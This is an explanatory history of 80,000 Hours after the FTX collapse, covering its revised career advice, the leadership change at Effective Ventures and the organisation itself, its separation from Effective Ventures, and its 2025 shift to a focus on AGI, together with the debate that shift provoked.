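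That is a fair defence of a short episode description, but Wiblin had said much the same in the interview itself, telling Bankman-Fried that when it comes to doing good, "you kind of want to just be risk neutral". He said that staking $10bn on an even chance of $20bn or nothing would be madness for an individual but "not so crazy" for an altruist. The expected value of that bet is exactly $10bn, so it is a bad bet if returns diminish at all. Wiblin granted that it might be only an even bet, but still thought altruists should be much more open to such gambles. He later regretted not asking about harm to others, on which 80,000 Hours had published an article in 2018.

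### How the advice changed

80,000 Hours first put out a short statement, *Regarding the collapse of FTX* (2022). 80,000 Hours did not yet know whether anyone had broken the law, but it condemned any immoral or illegal actions. It acknowledged that it had celebrated Bankman-Fried's apparent success and encouraged him to earn to give, and said it would start removing passages that held him up as a good example. The statement is unsigned and dates from about the time Lempel left for EV UK, so his part in it, if any, is unclear.

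By 17 November the interview page had a notice withdrawing the endorsement. On 30 November 80,000 Hours removed its links to the Future Fund, which it had recommended as a place to work and to apply for funding. Wiblin recorded a new introduction to the interview the next day, according to the episode notes from 80,000 Hours (2022).

80,000 Hours made a fuller admission in early 2023, under Brenton Mayer. In its review of 2021 and 2022, it said that featuring Bankman-Fried so prominently was "a mistake we deeply regret and feel humbled by". It kept the reader story and the interview page online as a public record, with notes about the collapse.

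80,000 Hours revised its advice in May 2023. Benjamin Todd, Cody Fenwick and Arden Koehler made the changes, with some input from other staff. Lempel had been on leave for six months by then.

The most general change was to the advice on risk. 80,000 Hours now told readers to usually pursue upsides only after limiting downsides, both for themselves and for the world. It also added much more advice on avoiding accidental harm. The article on earning to give now used Bankman-Fried as a negative example and discussed how the path can harm others or corrupt the person who takes it. It was more sceptical of highly ambitious versions, such as trying to become a billionaire, without ruling them out. An article on gaining influence put new emphasis on governance and accountability for people with a lot of influence.

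The staff also toned down their language about maximising. They now wrote of doing more good, or of doing good as one important goal among several, instead of doing the most good. They thought it plausible that Bankman-Fried's unusual willingness to maximise naively had contributed to the decisions behind FTX's collapse. They advised readers to cultivate good character and avoid anything that seems very wrong by common sense, even for a supposed greater good.

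80,000 Hours stopped listing founding new projects as a priority path, partly because FTX's funding was gone and partly because so many new projects already existed. It also slightly reduced its emphasis on joining the effective altruism community and began vetting the people in its case studies more thoroughly.

The organisation still stood by the vast majority of its advice, and the revision was probably about right for the site's ordinary readers. But a better article seems unlikely to have stopped Bankman-Fried, who, Todd noted, was a committed utilitarian (someone who judges acts by their effect on total wellbeing) before he encountered effective altruism. The revision seems more likely to help by making the advice less attractive to people like him and by making 80,000 Hours slower to endorse them.

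### Personal lessons and institutional ones

Todd also published his own reflections, which went further than the site had. He now thought it safest to assume that more than 1% of people drawn to effective altruism were dangerous (capable and ambitious, but reckless or deceptive), and he would no longer treat its members as more trustworthy than average. He suspected that he had wanted the movement to be winning, and suggested looking more closely at people who seem to be on one's own side and are doing unusually well. He thought he had made a mistake by linking 80,000 Hours so publicly with Bankman-Fried. He was also now more inclined to write about particular causes, such as AI safety, than about effective altruism itself.

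He distinguished the moderate version of earning to give from the ambitious one. He thought a software engineer who donates part of her salary had done nothing to deserve suspicion, and that extra donations had become roughly twice as valuable because so much money had vanished. The plan to become a billionaire relied on one very influential person and now had a bad record.

Several critics thought the problem was institutional. *The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest*, an entry in a criticism contest before the collapse, had argued that 80,000 Hours could not be trusted to cover a man whose donations supported its own movement. One of the contest's panellists highlighted it, but it won no prize. It did not predict fraud, but its argument did not depend on fraud, because a publication can be sincere about a donor and still be badly placed to judge him. The charities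 that housed 80,000 Hours took $26.8m from FTX and its foundation in 2022, the year the podcast sent listeners to the Future Fund's website.

Other readers complained that 80,000 Hours had repeated a false picture of Bankman-Fried as frugal. Wiblin replied that he had believed press reports, that Bankman-Fried had not corrected him, and that as far as he could remember nobody had contacted him after the episode to correct it. Another commenter said that some 80,000 Hours staff had been among the early Alameda employees who left in 2018 with a low opinion of Bankman-Fried. One of those who left has cited concerns about risk management and business ethics as part of the reason. If the commenter was right, 80,000 Hours had a warning available from its own staff and either missed it or gave it too little weight.

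The May 2023 revision only partly addresses this. In a footnote, 80,000 Hours supported significant governance reforms at important organisations, including doing more to avoid conflicts of interest, but explained that its written advice is mainly about personal career choices. Vetting case studies would help with the next reader story, but the list of changes includes no rule about disclosing financial ties to the people 80,000 Hours covers, which was the subject of the contest entry.

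### Lempel at EV UK

Lempel dealt with FTX mostly from outside 80,000 Hours. Because Effective Ventures' projects were not separate legal entities, any claim to recover FTX's money would fall on EV UK or EV US and could affect projects that had never dealt with FTX. The two charities' boards had begun to run them day to day, which Effective Ventures described as less than ideal. Two of EV UK's five trustees could take no part in decisions about FTX, because Nick Beckstead was chief executive of the FTX Foundation and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to its Future Fund.

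The charities were also poorly equipped for a crisis. Their projects had combined budgets of over $100m, yet in mid-2022 the charities had one in-house lawyer, who had just started. Some projects had already spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not paid.

Lempel became interim chief executive of EV UK in mid-November 2022. He had to handle the emergency there and help move the organisation to a better long-term structure, which meant coordinating the projects' legal, financial and communications strategies. The boards announced his appointment only after Zachary Robinson took the equivalent post at EV US in January 2023, and they apologised for the delay.

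The boards wrote that Lempel had worked "far more than full-time" and praised his dedication, wisdom and patience. In comments on the October 2023 Effective Ventures announcement, in which he named his successor, a colleague who had supported him in the role doubted that many people would have taken it on, or could have done it as well. A member of one project's staff, whom Lempel had once managed at 80,000 Hours, wrote there that his presence had let her and her colleagues get on with their work without worrying much about the charity behind them. People tend to be generous in farewell messages, but a year later Robinson, who had less reason to flatter him, recalled that the two of them had disagreed remarkably little.

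The main events at the two charities fell on both sides of his departure.

| Date | Event | Lempel in post? |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2022 | EV UK reports the collapse to the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales | Yes |
| 19 December 2022 | The Commission opens a statutory inquiry | Yes |
| 12 February 2023 | EV UK reports a past safeguarding incident involving a trustee | Yes |
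| September 2023 | The law firm Mintz completes an investigation for both charities | Yes |
| December 2023 | The charities announce settlements with the FTX estate | No |
| January 2024 | The Commission gives EV UK formal advice | No |
| May 2024 | The Commission publishes its report | No |

When the Commission announced its inquiry, Effective Ventures (2023) said that EV UK did not rely on FTX-related funds for its future operations. But Robinson wrote in October 2024 that both charities had been in a financial crisis, having counted on millions from FTX over the coming years while facing claims on the money already received.

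Mintz reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents and conducted dozens of interviews. It found no evidence that anyone at either charity, including the leaders of projects such as 80,000 Hours, had known of the fraud. Effective Ventures has not published the details, so outsiders have to take the finding largely on trust. The finding is also narrow, because people who didn't know of the fraud could still have missed warning signs.

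In the settlements, Effective Ventures paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, the full amount its two charities had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. EV UK's share was about $4.2m, or 16%, and EV US was responsible for the rest. Lempel had left by the time the settlements were announced, but he probably oversaw much of EV UK's preparation for them.

According to the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024), EV UK's trustees acted "diligently and quickly" to protect its funds after the collapse. They ring-fenced the FTX money and sought clearance from the National Crime Agency before dealing with it. The Commission found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts of interest over FTX funds, but it found weak controls. Until October 2022 new trustees did not have to disclose potential conflicts, and the charity had not consistently followed its own financial policies as its income grew.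 Effective Ventures (2024) presented the outcome as a finding of no wrongdoing, which is accurate but leaves out these weaknesses. The weaknesses mostly predate Lempel's year in the job, when most of the repairs were made. The Commission credited the trustees and did not assess his work separately.

During his term, the charities also made the decision that most annoyed the movement. In November and December 2022, on legal advice, they required central approval for anything their staff said publicly about FTX. The rule covered 80,000 Hours, so Lempel may have had more influence over its public response from EV UK than he would have had as its chief executive on leave. The charities eased the rule in late December and again in February 2023. The boards and later both chief executives shared responsibility for it, and no account records how much of it was Lempel's doing. Robinson thought the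 policy had made it much harder for the community to understand what had happened and had reduced trust in its leaders, but he was still unsure whether it had been a mistake, since it may have prevented undeserved lawsuits.

The charities hired more lawyers and experienced finance staff, tightened their rules on conflicts of interest and began background checks on anyone likely to give more than $50,000. Robinson doubted that even the new checks would have exposed FTX, and thought a charity would have needed at least an expert audit of the company's finances to do so.

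## The change of leadership and the narrower focus on AGI

For most of his thirteen months in charge of 80,000 Hours, Brenton Mayer was standing in for a chief executive who might return.

Mayer made large decisions as interim chief executive. Besides revising the advice and expanding the staff, 80,000 Hours restarted its headhunting service in 2023 and announced that December that it would leave Effective Ventures. But in its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours wrote that the changes of chief executive and interim arrangements had made ambitious plans harder to form and left the organisation uncertain. The decision most likely to have been postponed as a result was whether to concentrate on AI. Interim leadership can explain only part of that delay, though, because the next permanent chief executive took another fourteen months to announce a decision.

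### Choosing Niel Bowerman

Lempel announced his departure in an Effective Ventures post in autumn 2023, saying little would change in the short term because Mayer would carry on. 80,000 Hours published the vacancy notice on 29 November and gave candidates until 10 December to express interest. It thought it would probably promote one of its own staff, so it also invited interest in the senior post that a promotion would leave empty.

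The new chief executive would set the strategy, including which audiences to target, what to recommend to them and how to measure impact. They would also hire and dismiss senior staff. In its later strategy document, 80,000 Hours (2026) also gives the chief executive the final say on whether to start, spin out or close a programme. A temporary chief executive can make such choices, as Mayer did with headhunting, but a successor may soon reverse them.

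In *Announcing Niel Bowerman as the next CEO of 80,000 Hours*, Wiblin explained that he served on the selection committee with William MacAskill, the philosopher Hilary Greaves, Simran Dhaliwal and Max Daniel. The committee considered three internal candidates, dozens of people others had suggested and dozens of applicants. It scored the leading candidates on eight qualities, such as judgement, drive and understanding of the organisation, using staff surveys, work tests and the candidates' own accounts of their biggest successes and mistakes. It also consulted Lempel and Todd.

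The committee chose Niel Bowerman, who already worked at 80,000 Hours, and the boards of EV UK and EV US approved the choice in January 2024. Mayer expected to become chief operations officer. The search was wide but quick. Two of the five committee members were close to the organisation, since Wiblin worked there and MacAskill had co-founded it.

Bowerman got the job partly because the committee wanted a major change of direction. It thought Bowerman would shift 80,000 Hours' strategy "to keep up with events in the world". Lempel had expected no major change when he took over in 2022.

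### Independence from Effective Ventures

80,000 Hours completed its separation from Effective Ventures on 1 April 2025 and became two British organisations. 80,000 Hours Limited, a non-profit company, runs the programmes. The 80,000 Hours Foundation, a registered charity, receives donations and owns the intellectual property.

A reader of 80,000 Hours' forum post about its review asked why it needed both a charity and a company without charitable status. A staff member, Inés, explained that some of the work falls outside what the Charity Commission considers clearly charitable, such as advising someone who is considering joining a for-profit company. A charity alone could not do that work freely, and a company without charitable status would receive donations much less tax-efficiently. The charity therefore pays only for the clearly charitable work. The non-charitable company presumably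 often handles advice about jobs at AI companies, which is the most disputed kind.

The separation gave 80,000 Hours directors who, unlike Effective Ventures' boards, had no other projects to oversee. 80,000 Hours named five directors for the company:

- Konstantin Sietzy, of the UK government's AI Security Institute
- Alex Lawsen, of Open Philanthropy, who once managed 80,000 Hours' advisers
- Anna Weldon, of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a former Effective Ventures board member
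- Joshua Rosenberg, of the Forecasting Research Institute
- Emma Abele, former chief executive of the AI evaluator METR

Weldon is also a trustee of the Foundation, alongside Susan Shi, who was Effective Ventures' general counsel, and Katie Hearsum of Longview Philanthropy. The Charity Commission's *80,000 HOURS FOUNDATION* entry gives the charity's registration date as 7 March 2025.

These people know the work well, but several come from the same small network of funders and charities, so the new boards are more independent of Effective Ventures than of effective altruism. 80,000 Hours also gives the public less detail than it used to. It considered skipping its 2023 to mid-2025 review because it wasn't fundraising, then published a minimal one that it admitted was more positively framed than a longer version would have been. According to 80,000 Hours' *Organisational reviews*, short updates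 every six months have replaced the in-depth reviews.

### From first on the list to main focus

80,000 Hours changed its strategy on 20 March 2025, twelve days before the separation. Bowerman (2025) announced in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that the organisation would put its proactive effort into helping people work on a safe transition to AGI.

80,000 Hours had ranked AI first among the world's problems since 2016, to advise readers where their work was likely to do the most good. The new strategy also changed how staff would spend their own time, which the ranking alone didn't require, since an organisation can rank AI first and still write as much about nuclear weapons. Staff would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI and would greatly raise the bar for new articles and podcast episodes on other subjects. Older material would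 stay online, perhaps less prominently. New work would be judged by how much it helped AI go better, so research on engineered pandemics could still qualify.

80,000 Hours gave its reasons for the narrower focus in the website version of *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. It thought AI companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. Governments had not yet settled the laws and norms for AI, so people could still influence them. 80,000 Hours also had too few writers and researchers to cover AI well, and it wanted to do that before anything else.

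The first two reasons support ranking AI first, but only the shortage of staff explains why 80,000 Hours had to do less on other subjects. A writer working on global health is not writing about AI, so the website largely stopped producing new articles on other causes. The job board kept its other vacancies, with a higher bar for including them, because listing a job in global health takes little away from work on AI. 80,000 Hours called the strategy a bet and repeated that not everyone who wants to maximise their impact should work on AI.

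### What changed in each programme

The review, published in September 2025, describes the first months.

| Programme | Main changes | Figures in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Website | New AI section; articles on AI-enabled power grabs, catastrophic misuse and gradual disempowerment | 157,239 hours of engagement in 2024, up 3% in a year |
| Podcast | Recruitment to produce far more AI episodes | 560,000 hours a year at the June 2025 rate, against 374,880 in 2024 |
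| Video | New YouTube channel, AI in Context | 5.1 million views for its first long film |
| Job board | AI roles more prominent; less staff time on global health, climate and animal welfare | 142 people known to have found positions in 2024, and 40 so far in 2025 |
| Advising | Calls offered to people who could soon contribute to AI safety; higher bar for applicants | About 20% fewer calls as a result of the higher bar |
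| Headhunting | Language models draft lists of candidates | 15 hires in 2025 for roles that would probably have stayed empty |

Most of these figures measure reach, and even a film with 5.1 million views does little for AI safety careers unless some viewers change jobs. Some of the growth also began before the new strategy. The podcast had switched to video in late 2024, and by June 2025 YouTube accounted for 64% of its engagement. 80,000 Hours thought its YouTube audience might be less engaged than listeners elsewhere.

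The job board has better evidence of results. For 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* on late 2025, staff surveyed 91 organisations and learned of about 181 new placements. Among the 45 that gave usable answers, the board supplied about a fifth of the top candidates. It also sent them more weak applicants than in 2024.

Headhunting shows the limits of moving fast. A search once took two to five hours of human work, and automation had cut that to as little as five minutes. But by the end of 2025 the team was putting its development effort into searches that people run with AI help, because it thought a few excellent searches for top organisations were worth more than many good ones. A hiring post that De Santis coordinated in summer 2026 reports 187 searches for 79 organisations in one quarter, and more than 40 placements since 2025. Roughly half of the people employers eventually hired for such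 roles had never been in the database of more than 16,000 candidates.

### The argument over breadth

The forum version of 80,000 Hours' announcement started a long dispute. Some of the critics worked on AI themselves. One of them, Zach, was mostly persuaded of longtermism but thought a central organisation in effective altruism should not commit entirely to one cause. Zach noted that about 30% of people in the movement said they would not have got involved without its focus on their top cause, and that for most members that cause was not existential risk.

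Koehler accepted that the audience might shrink. She hoped a more urgent message would reach new people, including older people, and argued that careers differ so much in impact that a smaller audience might still do more good. If the audience fell by 30%, the average remaining reader would need to do about 43% more good to make up the loss. That is possible if a few careers account for most of the impact, but the review contains no data that could confirm it.

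Because of the change, an organiser of the University of Chicago group expected to stop sending people from its introductory course to 80,000 Hours for advice. Another commenter thought it would now be "a bit of a bait and switch" to do so. But the Chicago organisers had already been uneasy about presenting the calls as advice on every cause, and one defender of the change preferred 80,000 Hours to state its priority openly rather than only appear open to other causes, since readers would then be less likely to misjudge what the staff believe. Binksmith, replying for 80,000 Hours, suggested offering students several advice services and said the career guide would remain useful whatever cause they favoured.

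Several critics wanted a separate organisation for AI, so that the original could keep its name, search rankings and broad audience. Koehler replied that setting up a new organisation would take a lot of time, and the matter was urgent. More fundamentally, she thought an organisation that is impartial between causes should promote whichever it believes is most pressing. She leaned against a separate website but didn't rule it out. Her argument is consistent, but someone now has to build a replacement for the broad service, which will also take a lot of time.

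80,000 Hours conceded that its narrower focus on AGI would leave other causes more neglected. It pointed readers to two smaller advice services, Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers, and the Centre for Effective Altruism said it would keep promoting the general principles of effective altruism. Keeping old articles online will do little to protect the other causes, since the articles will lose readers without updates.

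Zach also doubted that AI risk should take priority unless one gives great weight to the far future or lets a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweigh everything else. Koehler thought the risk was high enough that the case for prioritising it didn't rely on tiny chances, though it might require caring somewhat about future beings. Others objected, correctly, that nobody needs a theory about the far future to want to survive, but this doesn't show that extra work on AI does more good than extra work on factory farming or global health. Zach and Koehler both guessed that AI was the most pressing problem, but they disagreed about how far an organisation with a general remit should act on such a guess.

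### The bet on short timelines

A commenter, Håkon, warned that 80,000 Hours could lose credibility for years if AI levelled off. Another commenter, untanglerfish, asked the organisation to commit publicly to broadening again if, for example, investment in AI fell below a stated amount or models failed a stated benchmark by 2030. 80,000 Hours said it planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, but would need fairly strong reasons to change course. In its May 2026 strategy, it says its focus would change if AI were no longer the most pressing problem, but it names no event that would trigger a review.

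AI progress has not levelled off since, so that test has not come. Short timelines make the problem more urgent, but they also leave less time for advice to students to pay off. People usually take about two years to change careers after discovering 80,000 Hours, so someone who discovered it in 2025 would change careers in 2027. That would leave three years of work before AGI if it came in 2030, or thirteen if it came in 2040. Headhunting and outreach to experienced people make more sense on short timelines, and 80,000 Hours has expanded both.

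Chana Messinger, the new head of video, said the announcement did not fully make the case for the change, which she said might be a mistake. Koehler had reviewed the draft and wished she had done more to show that staff had weighed the downsides. She later responded to a charge that 80,000 Hours was treating the comparison of causes as finished. She said every organisation has to aim at some intermediate outcome on the way to doing good.

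### The advice in late 2026

80,000 Hours has since focused more firmly on AI. In May 2026 it called the existential-scale issues arising from advanced AI the most pressing problems "by a considerable margin". Its September 2026 menu of career reviews put nine AI paths ahead of "other top paths", which included journalism, nuclear security and earning to give. Those other paths also included founding new organisations, which 80,000 Hours had dropped from its priority paths after FTX collapsed.

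80,000 Hours received 9,444 applications for advising in 2024 and held 1,317 calls. By November 2026, its website offered a free AI career adviser to anyone, alongside calls with staff, which helped it reach people its human advisers could not.

Some of its advice is now for people who will not change jobs. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) still encourages readers to work on the problem full time if they can, but accepts that most can't. He argues that large majorities in the US, Europe and Australia already want more careful AI development but do not yet treat it as a top priority, and that politicians would act if voters did. This gives people who are a poor fit for an AI career a way to help with AI without leaving jobs they do well.

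### Lempel's later work on AI

Lempel's work moved in the same direction at other organisations. Berger hired him in autumn 2023 as a senior adviser on global catastrophic risks, and he started at Open Philanthropy at the beginning of 2024. Within weeks he became interim managing director for that area, which included grants on advanced AI and biosecurity. Berger hoped to make the appointment permanent, but said the job was very big and both men wanted time to try it out. Berger also described 80,000 Hours as one of Open Philanthropy's major grantees, so Lempel had gone from leading a grantee to a senior post at its funder.

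Open Philanthropy's staff profile still described his leadership of the area as interim, and the grantmaker separately advertised for a managing director. Besides his advisory work, Lempel now sits on the board of Forethought, an organisation that researches the transition to advanced AI.
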